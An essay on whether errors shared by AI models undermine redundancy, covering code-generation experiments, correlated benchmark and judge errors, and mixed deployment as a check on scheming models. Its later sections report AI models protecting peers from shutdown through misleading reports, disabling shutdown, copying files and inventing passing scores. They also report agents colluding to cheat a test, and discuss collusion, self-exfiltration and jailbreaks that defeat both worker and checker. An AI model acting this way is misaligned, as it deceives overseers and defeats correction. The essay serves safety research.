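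However, a buyer can choose the strong model, and diversity did not improve on using that model alone. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.69 of the possible gain with five versions. Nogueira and colleagues advise developers to measure the best single model before paying for several.

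Programs failed together even more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. The researchers scored each pair of programs by how many standard deviations its shared failures were above the number expected by chance. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. Edge cases test a few difficult conditions that many programs miss in the same way. On one problem, for example, many programs used a loop that was too slow for large inputs when a simple formula would have worked.

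These scores exaggerate the difference because each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. Two programs with identical failures score 3 on ten tests but about 4.4 on twenty. The share of pairs with significantly more joint failures than chance predicts rose only from 66 to 72 percent.

Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw of using only overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the arrangement of its contents mattered. The researchers say this creates an illusion of diversity. The shared flaw matters less for voting, because a voter can still outvote programs that fail on different inputs. But different inputs in service could make those programs fail together.

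### Mixing languages, and people with models

The results of the third experiment were more favourable to language diversity. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to solve three problems from the contest archive that van der Meulen and Revilla had used. They then paired the programs, counting a pair as failing only when both programs failed. On the problem of halving and tripling numbers, pairs of AI-written C++ and Java programs failed 44,378 times less often than single programs, while pairs of human-written programs in the same languages failed 193 times less often.

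That factor applies to a pool from which the researchers had removed the less reliable programs, leaving an average failure probability of 0.00005. A program that failed one of the 5,000 tests would have a failure probability of 0.0002, so at least three-quarters of the programs in this pool must have passed every test. A few faulty programs could therefore determine the result, and the researchers advise caution about figures at such low failure rates. On another problem, human C++ and Java pairs improved by a factor of 817 and AI pairs by a factor of 349. The smaller language effect that Nogueira and colleagues measured on 224 problems is a better guide.

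Pairs of one human-written and one AI-written program usually did best. On the second problem, at a failure probability of 0.00001, these mixed pairs failed 407 times less often than single programs, compared with 212 times for human pairs and 119 times for AI pairs. Littlewood and Miller's model predicts this kind of advantage when different inputs are hard for people and for AI models.

The first problem shows that such a difference can come from a single kind of input. Human-written programs failed about 43 percent of the time on 3,725 of its 5,000 tests, while programs from commercial AI models failed about 2.5 percent of the time on the same tests. Exactly 3,725 of the tests have the larger number first, and van der Meulen and Revilla had already found that many human programs mishandled this case. The commercial models mostly handled it correctly, perhaps because people have discussed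 the problem online for years. The openly available models that the researchers ran themselves did poorly on the same tests.

Almeida and colleagues also varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Higher temperatures made AI pairs more diverse on two of the problems but produced fewer usable programs. On one problem, the number fell from 3,723 at the lowest setting to 1,964 at the highest.

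### Evidence from newer models

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models Ron and colleagues tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Nogueira and colleagues mostly tested smaller or older ones. Better models might share fewer mistakes, or they might make fewer mistakes but share most of those that remain, as happened with van der Meulen's contest programs. Three studies from October and November 2026 offer some evidence, but none measured voting.

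Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 changes to real software in which the human author had introduced a defect that someone later fixed. They gave the original tasks to eleven models without mentioning the defects. On average, the models completed 61 percent of the tasks, but only 15 percent without the defect, so about three-quarters of their successful solutions had the same defect as the human author's. When the researchers described the defect, the models handled 91 percent of cases, which suggests that they mainly had trouble noticing it.

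This result is a reason to doubt that people and models will complement each other in real software as well as they did on contest problems. But the researchers chose tasks on which a person had already made a mistake, so the result doesn't show how often models and people share mistakes in general. It also doesn't show whether two models miss the same defects.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on finding bugs rather than avoiding them. The models searched 20 software projects for 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed. When GPT-5.6 Luna missed a bug in all nine attempts, other models found it only 5 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent when Luna found it in every attempt. A second model used as a reviewer is therefore likely to miss many of the bugs that the first one missed.

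The models also reported many real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed. Paina and colleagues compared bugs of the same type and found that Luna's attempts typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. This suggests that human reviewers may add more to an AI reviewer than another run of the same model would.

A stronger prompt might produce more variety than Nogueira and colleagues' request for unconventional solutions. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) found that pooling ordinary answers from 24 models gave fewer distinct algorithms than suitably prompting one model, for example by showing it its earlier answers and asking for something different. However, they measured differences between algorithms, and programs with different algorithms can still fail on the same inputs.

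### What a version costs now

At $100 an hour, the students' 48 hours of work on each Knight–Leveson launch program would cost $4,800. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026), two AI agents wrote 34 chess programs in 17 languages. A first working version typically cost an estimated $2 to $30 in a mainstream language and $60 to $480 in a more difficult one. A chess program usually has 500 to 5,000 lines, so it is no smaller than the launch program.

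Checking the versions still takes work. The agents overestimated how well their chess programs played, and a few used an existing chess library instead of writing their own program. Two versions that call the same library would share its faults, even if they were written in different languages.

Cheaper code also makes it easier to buy one good program. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) reports that tests of ten utility programs with random and deliberately varied inputs found 19 distinct failures in the existing versions and 5 in the AI-written ones. Shape of Code suggests that AI-written code need not become as reliable as compiler output, as long as different vendors' models do not make correlated mistakes. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, models from different vendors did make correlated mistakes.

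Cheap versions may be more useful in back-to-back testing than in service. If a developer picked ten of Ron and colleagues' 48 programs at random, there would be a better than 99 percent chance that some failed on the 419 inputs and others did not. Running those ten on about 7,000 random inputs would then give a 95 percent chance of seeing them disagree on at least one of the 419. A person who worked out the right answer could find the circle mistake and correct it in every version, whereas in a vote among three random programs, there would be a 31 percent chance that the wrong answer won.

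## Errors shared by separately trained AI models

AI models also answer questions, grade each other's work and make forecasts. Shared errors take less work to study on these tasks than in programs, because public leaderboards already hold hundreds of models' answers to the same questions.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. Hugging Face's had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042. The researchers counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models often agree just by both being right. On average, the two chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on Hugging Face and 60 percent on HELM, compared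 with 13 and 33 percent if they had picked at random among the wrong options.

The researchers then used a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its rate of agreement when the others stay the same:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of average accuracy with nothing listed below in common | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
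| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, choosing a model from a second company lowers expected agreement only from about 62 to 60 percent. Two models that are both well above average agree about 74 percent of the time, even if they come from different companies.

A company's name also does not always indicate a model's origins. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Two Meta models, one based on the other, agreed on 97 percent of such questions.

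When one model grades another, shared wrong answers can inflate the score. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and marks another model's answers correct when they match its own. The other model is right on 70, and both are wrong on 15, so both are right on 65. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of the 15, the judge accepts those 9 as well as the 65, for a total of 74, four more than the other model got right. The judge also rejects right answers to questions it got wrong, so it underrates models more accurate than itself. Kim and colleagues found both effects, and judges often gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company.

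They also asked 20 models to rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between their ratings and a person's had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated. In a simulation, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the jobs.

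Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity across all questions, including those the models got right. Their measure compares how often two models agree, c, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, e:

κ = (c − e)/(1 − e).

If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with m options, then

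e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).

Two models that are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions would agree on 65.3 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 80 percent, κ is 0.42. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The groups with more accurate models had more similar mistakes. In a separate test, nine AI models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge gave a smaller Qwen model 71 percent and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51 percent to 41 percent.

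### What independent models would do

All these results depend on how independent models are expected to behave. Random guessing is a poor baseline if one wrong option is much more tempting than the others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that get it wrong choose one of them 75 percent of the time and each of the others 12.5 percent of the time. If two models both got it wrong independently, they would choose the same option 59 percent of the time, close to the 60 percent on HELM.

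Separately trained models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concluded that the three models were effectively one forecaster with some noise.

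The questions had closed between 2019 and 2025, so the models might have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged the 27 percent on which all three models were extremely confident and right. Removing these questions changed the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78. However, this check would miss an answer that only one or two of the models had seen.

A bigger problem is that Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters tossed separate coins to choose between forecasts of 30 and 70 percent, and half the answers turned out to be "yes", the correlation between their errors would be 0.86, higher than for any pair of models in the study. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models share mistaken beliefs. The accuracy figures are better evidence, because the Metaculus crowd's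 average squared error was about half that of the models, so at least some of the models' errors were avoidable.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that excess agreement depends on the chosen baseline. When they reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data, allowing some questions to be harder than others, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

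For example, two models answer 1,000 questions. Both get the same 800 right, and each fails on half of the other 200, so each has an overall failure rate of 10%. A baseline that uses only overall accuracy predicts 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 joint failures, while one that also accounts for difficulty predicts 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50.

| Joint failures observed | Compared with the accuracy baseline of 10 | Compared with the difficulty baseline of 50 |
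|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4.5 times as many | Slightly fewer |
| 50 | 5 times as many | The same |
| 80 | 8 times as many | 1.6 times as many |

The difficulty baseline has its own weakness, because researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' answers. If nearly every model makes the same mistake on a question, the question will look hard, much as programmers' shared blind spots count as difficulty in the Eckhardt–Lee model. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost unrelated, and their similarities appeared only when the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

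Jo and colleagues could not determine whether the HELM models share errors beyond what difficulty explains. They conclude that the Hugging Face models share some errors for reasons other than difficulty, because some of those models clustered by contributor and model family in a way that subject specialisms did not explain.

Joint failures limit how much a second model can help a buyer, whatever their explanation. In the second row of the table, a second model can correct at most half of the first model's failures under either baseline. The explanation matters more when the buyer is choosing another model. If difficulty accounts for all the joint failures, another model with the same strengths will probably do no better. In the third row, a less similar model might avoid about 30 of the 80 joint failures.

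Mistakes in the answer key can also make models' errors look more alike than they are. Suppose two models choose between two options and each makes independent mistakes on 5 percent of questions, but the key is wrong on a random 3 percent of questions. Each model will appear wrong about 7.7 percent of the time, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.33. As models improve, errors in the key make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes, which could partly explain why measured similarity rises with accuracy.

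### Results for newer models

The best evidence on leading models from 2026 concerns their use as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. They used one general dataset and one about safety. The last row of the table applies the two-out-of-three formula to the average error rates:

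| | General (400 pairs) | Safety (300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between judges' errors | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Average judge wrong | 8% | 29% |
| Majority of the three wrong | 6.7% | 32% |
| Majority wrong if errors were independent | 1.8% | 20% |

Voting helped only slightly on the general dataset and did slightly worse than the average judge on safety. Hossain and colleagues used smaller models' answers to estimate how difficult each question was, and adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlations among leading models. But the questions that are hard for smaller models may not be the ones that are hard for the best models. Some shared errors may also be cases where the dataset's preferred response is debatable.

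Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small open ones, with a correlation of 0.07 on the general dataset. Even so, the majority vote of six leading judges and five small ones was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the original three. On safety, the larger group was right more often, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent.

A buyer also needs to know how a different model compares with another copy of the same one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares the two directly, using 15 small models that estimated numerical quantities. The table adds two comparisons from Hossain and colleagues. The rows come from different tasks, so figures can be compared only within a row.

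| | More closely related | Less closely related |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimates by small models | 0.91 (same model asked twice) | 0.59 (different models) |
| Judging by small models | 0.36 to 0.39 (same model trained twice) | 0.24 (different models) |
| Judging by leading models | 0.40 (same company) | 0.42 (different companies) |

If n answers have an average error correlation of r, averaging them reduces error about as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent answers. For the numerical estimates, this is at most 1.1 independent answers when all the answers come from one model and 1.7 when they come from different models, however many are averaged. Adding a different model is better than adding a copy, but adding more models soon stops helping. The last row gives no sign that using models from different companies helps, though it compares different models from one company, not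 copies of one model.

Copies of a strong model can share most of their errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested how well models inferred the hidden goals or habits of teammates. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11 percent. But the chance that three copies were all wrong fell only from 16 percent for GPT-5.4-mini to 9 percent for Opus 5.5. If the Opus 5.5 copies had made errors independently, that chance would have been 0.15 percent. The paper does not report the same figure for a mixture of different companies' models in this comparison.

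Voting among different models can also be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote did not always select that model's answer.

Buyers may be able to find models that differ more. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared ordinary writing by 38 models. The researchers measured how much better a compression program could shrink two models' responses together than separately, and corrected for how often each character appeared. On ten unrelated tests, all pairs were checked for how much more they agreed on wrong answers than a baseline predicted. This excess was about half as large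 for the pairs with the least similar writing as for the most similar pairs. The baseline accounted for some wrong answers being more tempting than others, but not fully for differences in difficulty. The researchers did not test whether choosing dissimilar models improves a vote.

### Why separate models might share errors

Overlapping training data is the most obvious cause, since companies train their models on much of the same public internet. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically why this matters. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can learn about only from examples. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of containing nobody from the group. If it contains nobody, three models trained on it will all lack information about the group, and retraining them on the same sample will not help. If each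 model has its own random sample, the chance that all three lack this information is 5 percent.

Evidence from real models is weaker. Spiro found that people's forecasting biases before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases across five subjects. The models could have learned these biases from human writing, but five subjects are too few to be confident. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 questions about the world's writing systems. Shared gaps in their training text could explain this, but the questions may simply have been hard.

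Companies can also train a model on another model's outputs, a practice called *distillation*. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. A model trained this way may also learn the other model's mistakes, so an American and a Chinese model could be less independent than their base training suggests. It is not clear from the dispute how many errors distillation transfers. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers partly to avoid this complication, but a company can also distill another company's model.

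Similar training methods could also lead models to share errors. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions. Their results also suggest that using Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture that most language models use, might not make models different enough. Hossain and colleagues tested one training method directly by giving three models extra training on human preferences. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This method alone therefore probably does not explain the high correlations among leading models, although the models tested were small and the extra training was limited.

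Shared evaluations are a plausible cause of shared errors, but there is little direct evidence for this. Companies that use the same public tests to decide which faults to fix will tend to leave the faults those tests miss, as programmers do when they share an acceptance test. To measure this effect, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models using different tests. More generally, Goel and colleagues note that the effects of shared errors are hard to establish because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable.

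### Deception and reward hacking

Shared errors would be especially serious if they involved deception or *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. There seem to be no published measurements of whether separately trained models do these things in the same situations. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research that found covert actions, a possible sign of scheming, in models from five companies, but this finding doesn't show how often different models act covertly on the same tasks. If two models each deceive their users in 1 percent of tasks, the share of tasks in which both do so could be anywhere from 0 to 1 percent.

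Among these studies, Hossain and colleagues' safety dataset is the closest substitute for a test of whether a model would miss another model's deception or take part in it. But the dataset measures whether models agree with human preferences about safety, and a model could judge these responses well and still do either.

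## How far lessons from software versions apply to AI models

Some researchers want companies to use several AI lineages to protect against deception. They worry about *misaligned* models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, and especially about *scheming* models, which hide such aims while pursuing them. If models from one lineage are scheming, an honest model from another might expose them or limit the harm.

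### One honest model or one dishonest one

If one copy of a model is scheming, the other copies probably are too. In *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, Nardo (2025) recommends that a company that fully trusts none of its models run a mixture of them rather than only copies of the one it trusts most. Nardo thinks honest minorities can prevent more harm than scheming minorities can cause. An honest model could reveal a backdoor in another model's code, or show abilities that the others had concealed in tests. But a single schemer could copy itself to an outside server, or ruin a research project by corrupting a small part of it. Nuclear engineers face a similar choice when they decide whether either of two protection systems may act alone.

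Nardo gives an example with ten models. There is a 20 percent chance that all of them scheme and a 20 percent chance that none does. Otherwise, each model schemes independently. The probability is 10 percent for the most trusted model and 20 percent for each of the others. In the mixture, the most trusted model does 19 percent of the work and the other nine share the rest equally. The first row of the table is Nardo's, and the other rows follow from the same assumptions.

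| How the risk of disaster depends on the share of schemers | Most trusted model only | Mixture of ten |
|---|---|---|
| It rises with the fifth power of the share, so that 50% schemers bring a 3% risk | 26% | 20% |
| It rises in proportion to the share | 26% | 31% |
| Any schemer causes a disaster | 26% | 73% |

Nearly all of the 20 percent in the first row comes from the case where every model schemes, and no mixture of these models can prevent that case.

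Nardo's *Ensuring safety in mixed deployment* (2026) turns the argument into a formula. Let p be the probability that the models' common training process produces schemers, and ε the probability that any one model turns out the opposite way. If the risk of disaster equals the share of schemers raised to the power η, then with many models it is

p(1 − ε)^η + (1 − p)ε^η.

Variety means that a few models are honest in bad cases, where most scheme, but also that a few scheme in good cases, where most are honest. With p = 0.1 and identical copies, the risk is 10 percent. If ε is also 0.1, variety lowers the risk to 9 percent when η is 2 and to 6 percent when η is 5, but raises it to 18 percent when η is 1.

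The main uncertainty is therefore how much an honest minority can do. One commenter on Nardo's first post considered a model with a 50 percent chance of being misaligned and, if misaligned, a 30 percent chance of copying itself out, which gives a total risk of 15 percent. A half-and-half mixture of an honest and a misaligned model is better only if it at least halves the misaligned model's chance of success. The commenter doubted that halving that model's opportunities would reduce its chance of success much, and was unsure whether adding an honest monitor would reduce it enough. They still favoured letting the most trusted model act while others check it, and suggested testing this with deliberately misaligned models.

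Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, similarly argue that layering safety techniques adds protection only to the extent that the techniques fail under different conditions. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) goes further than Nardo, arguing that full alignment is mathematically impossible and that people should therefore promote competing agents with different misalignments so that none dominates. But agents that keep one another from dominating may still harm people.

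*We're quite lucky that labs are building AI* takes the opposite view, arguing that a company with an unusual design adds a risk of its own. Suppose each of five lineages has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. If they always go wrong together, the total risk is 2 percent, but if they go wrong independently, it is 9.6 percent. This is a strong objection to creating new lineages that can act freely in the world, but a much weaker one to using an existing lineage as a checker, because that lineage's risk is already there.

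### What changes when the versions are AI models

Software teams work from a written specification, which other people can read and correct. An AI model acquires its aims in training, and nobody can reliably read them from the finished model. This makes a second, different model more valuable, because a buyer can't instead pay to inspect one model's aims line by line, as the companies at Darlington inspected their code. It also makes it harder to tell whether two models really differ. They may look different and still share a hidden aim, and overlapping training data can act as an unwritten shared specification.

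Diversity is less valuable, at least for voting, when a system's actions are open-ended. A reactor protection system either trips the reactor or does not, while an AI agent may take hundreds of actions to complete a task. Two good agents will rarely take the same actions, so comparing them directly would produce constant disagreement. A company can instead have one model do the work and ask the others a narrow question about it, such as whether the code it wrote contains a backdoor.

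Checking models raise false alarms even when asked narrow questions. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions per task and a checking model wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions. The checker will interrupt 87 percent of harmless tasks. If either of two checkers can interrupt, and their false alarms are independent, the figure rises to 98 percent. Requiring both to flag the same action reduces it to about 2 percent, but a harmful action then gets through whenever either checker misses it.

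Knight and Leveson could compare every output with that of their gold program. A research plan or policy memo often has no reference answer, and people may not be able to tell which of two models is right. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that models seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual and writing tasks. Without a reference answer, a second model is more useful for detecting problems, because the buyer has few other ways to notice them, but less useful for resolving them. If two models accuse each other of scheming, that is useful evidence that at least one of them is scheming, even when nobody can tell which.

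Some accusations, such as a claim to have found a backdoor, are easier to settle because the accusing model can supply the input that triggers it, and a person or a simple program can test that input. For tasks whose results are easy to verify, Nardo suggests running every model and keeping an answer that passes, which multiplies the running cost by the number of models. A cheaper method is to start with the most trusted model and, if its answer fails, try the model least related to it.

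Frequent replacement makes diversity less valuable, because evidence about a pair of models soon goes out of date. A pair in service for three months would need more than 500 tests a day to pass the 46,000 tests that support a failure rate of one in 10,000, and would be due for replacement when the testing ended. A model can also change under the same name. *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication study, reports that the original researchers reran Google's Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged set-up and got different results, possibly because of an update to the service. One advantage of frequent replacement is that a company can quickly drop a lineage that behaves suspiciously.

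Diversity helps most where the work can safely stop. For example, a company can hold back a software change for human review if even one honest checker objects. Many AI tasks are more like this than like flying an aircraft. Defending a network during an attack is an exception, because stopping the defender may be what the attacker wants. The models then have to resolve their disagreement quickly, and a second lineage helps less.

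Attackers also choose their inputs, whereas the experiments on software versions mostly used random ones. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites evidence that *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, transfer from one model to another. An attacker who looks for prompts that work on both the worker and the checker can make them fail together far more often than they would in ordinary use.

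### Coordination is different from coincidence

Two versions of a flight program may fail together unintentionally, but two AI models might do so deliberately. One model could recognise another's output and treat it leniently, or leave text that changes what the other does. Two models might also cooperate because it makes their separate aims easier to reach. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) calls unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion. The paper notes that decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through explicit communication, so correlated behaviour alone does not prove that models are communicating.

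The Eckhardt–Lee model does not cover coordination, because it assumes that the versions do not affect each other. In the earlier example of hard inputs, each version failed with probability 0.001 and both failed together with probability 0.0001. If the second version coordinates with the first whenever the first fails, the probability that both fail rises to 0.001 and the second gives no protection.

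Models can coordinate to some extent without exchanging messages. Two players who must name the same number from 1 to 100 will match on average once in 100 attempts if they choose at random, but people do better by choosing numbers that stand out, such as 1 or 100. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave AI models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier coordination experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told only to pick an answer, the models matched each other more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. More reasoning did not help.

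Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups, which supports Nardo's suggestion that schemers from different lineages would find it harder to work together. But the games were harmless and the models had no reason to hide what they were doing.

More worrying evidence comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models from several American and Chinese developers on tasks where one model's work affected whether another was shut down. Without being told to, all eight sometimes protected the other model by giving misleading information, disabling the shutdown process or copying its files to safety. The rate reached 99 percent in some conditions.

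One of these tests closely resembles the proposed use of a second model as a checker. A model had to score 20 of another model's outputs, and it had information that a low score would lead to the other model's removal. The researchers chose outputs that deserved to fail and checked whether the model invented a passing score.

The replication confirmed the main pattern in five models, though its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. Four models protected a human employee from dismissal about as much as they protected an AI from shutdown. This suggests that they were not loyal to AIs in particular, but a company that needs an honest checker would still have a problem. Not telling the checker what will happen to the other model might help. The replication did not compare peers from a model's own lineage with peers from another, so it cannot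 show whether a checker from a second lineage would be stricter.

Agents have also coordinated outside such staged tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test. Copies of one internal model did most of this, so the incident shows how copies can cooperate but provides little evidence about models from separate lineages.

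Two models could coordinate even if their benchmark errors show little correlation. Suppose each model independently gets 5 percent of benchmark questions wrong, but both approve any code that contains a certain marker. If the marker appears in one task in 100,000, a benchmark of 10,000 questions has a 90 percent chance of not including it. The models would then look independent, even though each would approve code containing the marker if the other wrote it. Models also usually answer benchmark questions alone, so they have no opportunity to influence or recognise each other. To look for coordination, testers have to let one model see the other's work and give it some reason to be lenient.

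### What another lineage costs

Software versions can share requirements and system tests, but a new frontier lineage needs its own data, researchers and computing. Sharing some of these with an existing lineage could save money, but anything shared could also cause both lineages to fail together.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that by July 2026 the most expensive training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. This covers only hardware and energy for the run itself. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Staff costs are extra, and in 2024 Epoch AI put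 them at 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of the models it studied.

Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, puts the cost of training a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时* (2026). He works for an equipment seller, not a model developer, but the figure is plausible if it includes the experiments as well as the final run. He adds that a new model replaces each one within months. Paying this amount once a year to keep a lineage current would cost a funder $15 billion to $25 billion over five years.

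Nardo calls separate base training for every variant "prohibitive" and recommends making variants later in the process. A developer could train one base model, then give each copy a different written description of its character or a different training objective. This is far cheaper, but the variants all inherit whatever the base model learned, much as programming teams given the same specification share any errors in it.

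### Lineages that already exist and lineages built for safety

Competing companies have already paid to develop several lineages of frontier models. A company that wants a second lineage to check its own model pays only to use it, just as a developer can compile a program with several existing compilers. Nardo suggests that each AI company should use its rivals' models to monitor its most dangerous work. The companies would need a secure way to do this, perhaps on a third party's servers. As one commenter pointed out, they would probably also have to prevent the rival's model from helping with anything except monitoring. If the rival's model is much less capable, another copy of the company's own model might still be the better monitor.

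However, competing companies do not design their models to fail differently. They copy methods that work, and may train on each other's outputs. Epoch AI suggests that a competitor who learns from the leaders could replicate their results for a fraction of the original cost. If so, the cheapest new model lineages are likely to be the least independent. The evidence for such savings is thin. Epoch AI looked at two smaller Chinese companies and found that MiniMax's spending fitted this pattern but Z.ai's did not.

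The case for public or charitable funding is therefore strongest for a lineage that companies have no commercial reason to build. Since a different owner alone would not make the lineage different, the funder would have to require different training objectives and tests, as well as training data that overlaps less with the usual web collections and contains no text written by the models the new lineage will check. This would be forced diversity, but engineers know even less about which requirements matter than they do for software versions. Requiring a different style of answer would probably achieve little, since Tieman and Markou found that the pairs of models whose ordinary responses were least similar in meaning had almost the same excess of shared wrong answers as the most similar pairs.

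A funded lineage would not need to do everything a leading model does. Airbus's secondary computers and Sizewell B's second protection system are useful partly because they do less. A model built only to find backdoors or false reports might cost much less than a frontier model, and would add less risk if it had no power to act. But it might miss what a more capable scheming model was hiding.

Before spending billions on a separate lineage of models, a funder could train pairs of small models that differ in only one respect, such as data or training objective. Researchers could plant the same kinds of sabotage in work for each pair to review and count how often both models missed it. They could then repeat the test with each model able to see the other's verdict. Small models might not behave like large ones, but a difference that had no effect in these trials would be a poor reason to pay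 for a whole lineage.
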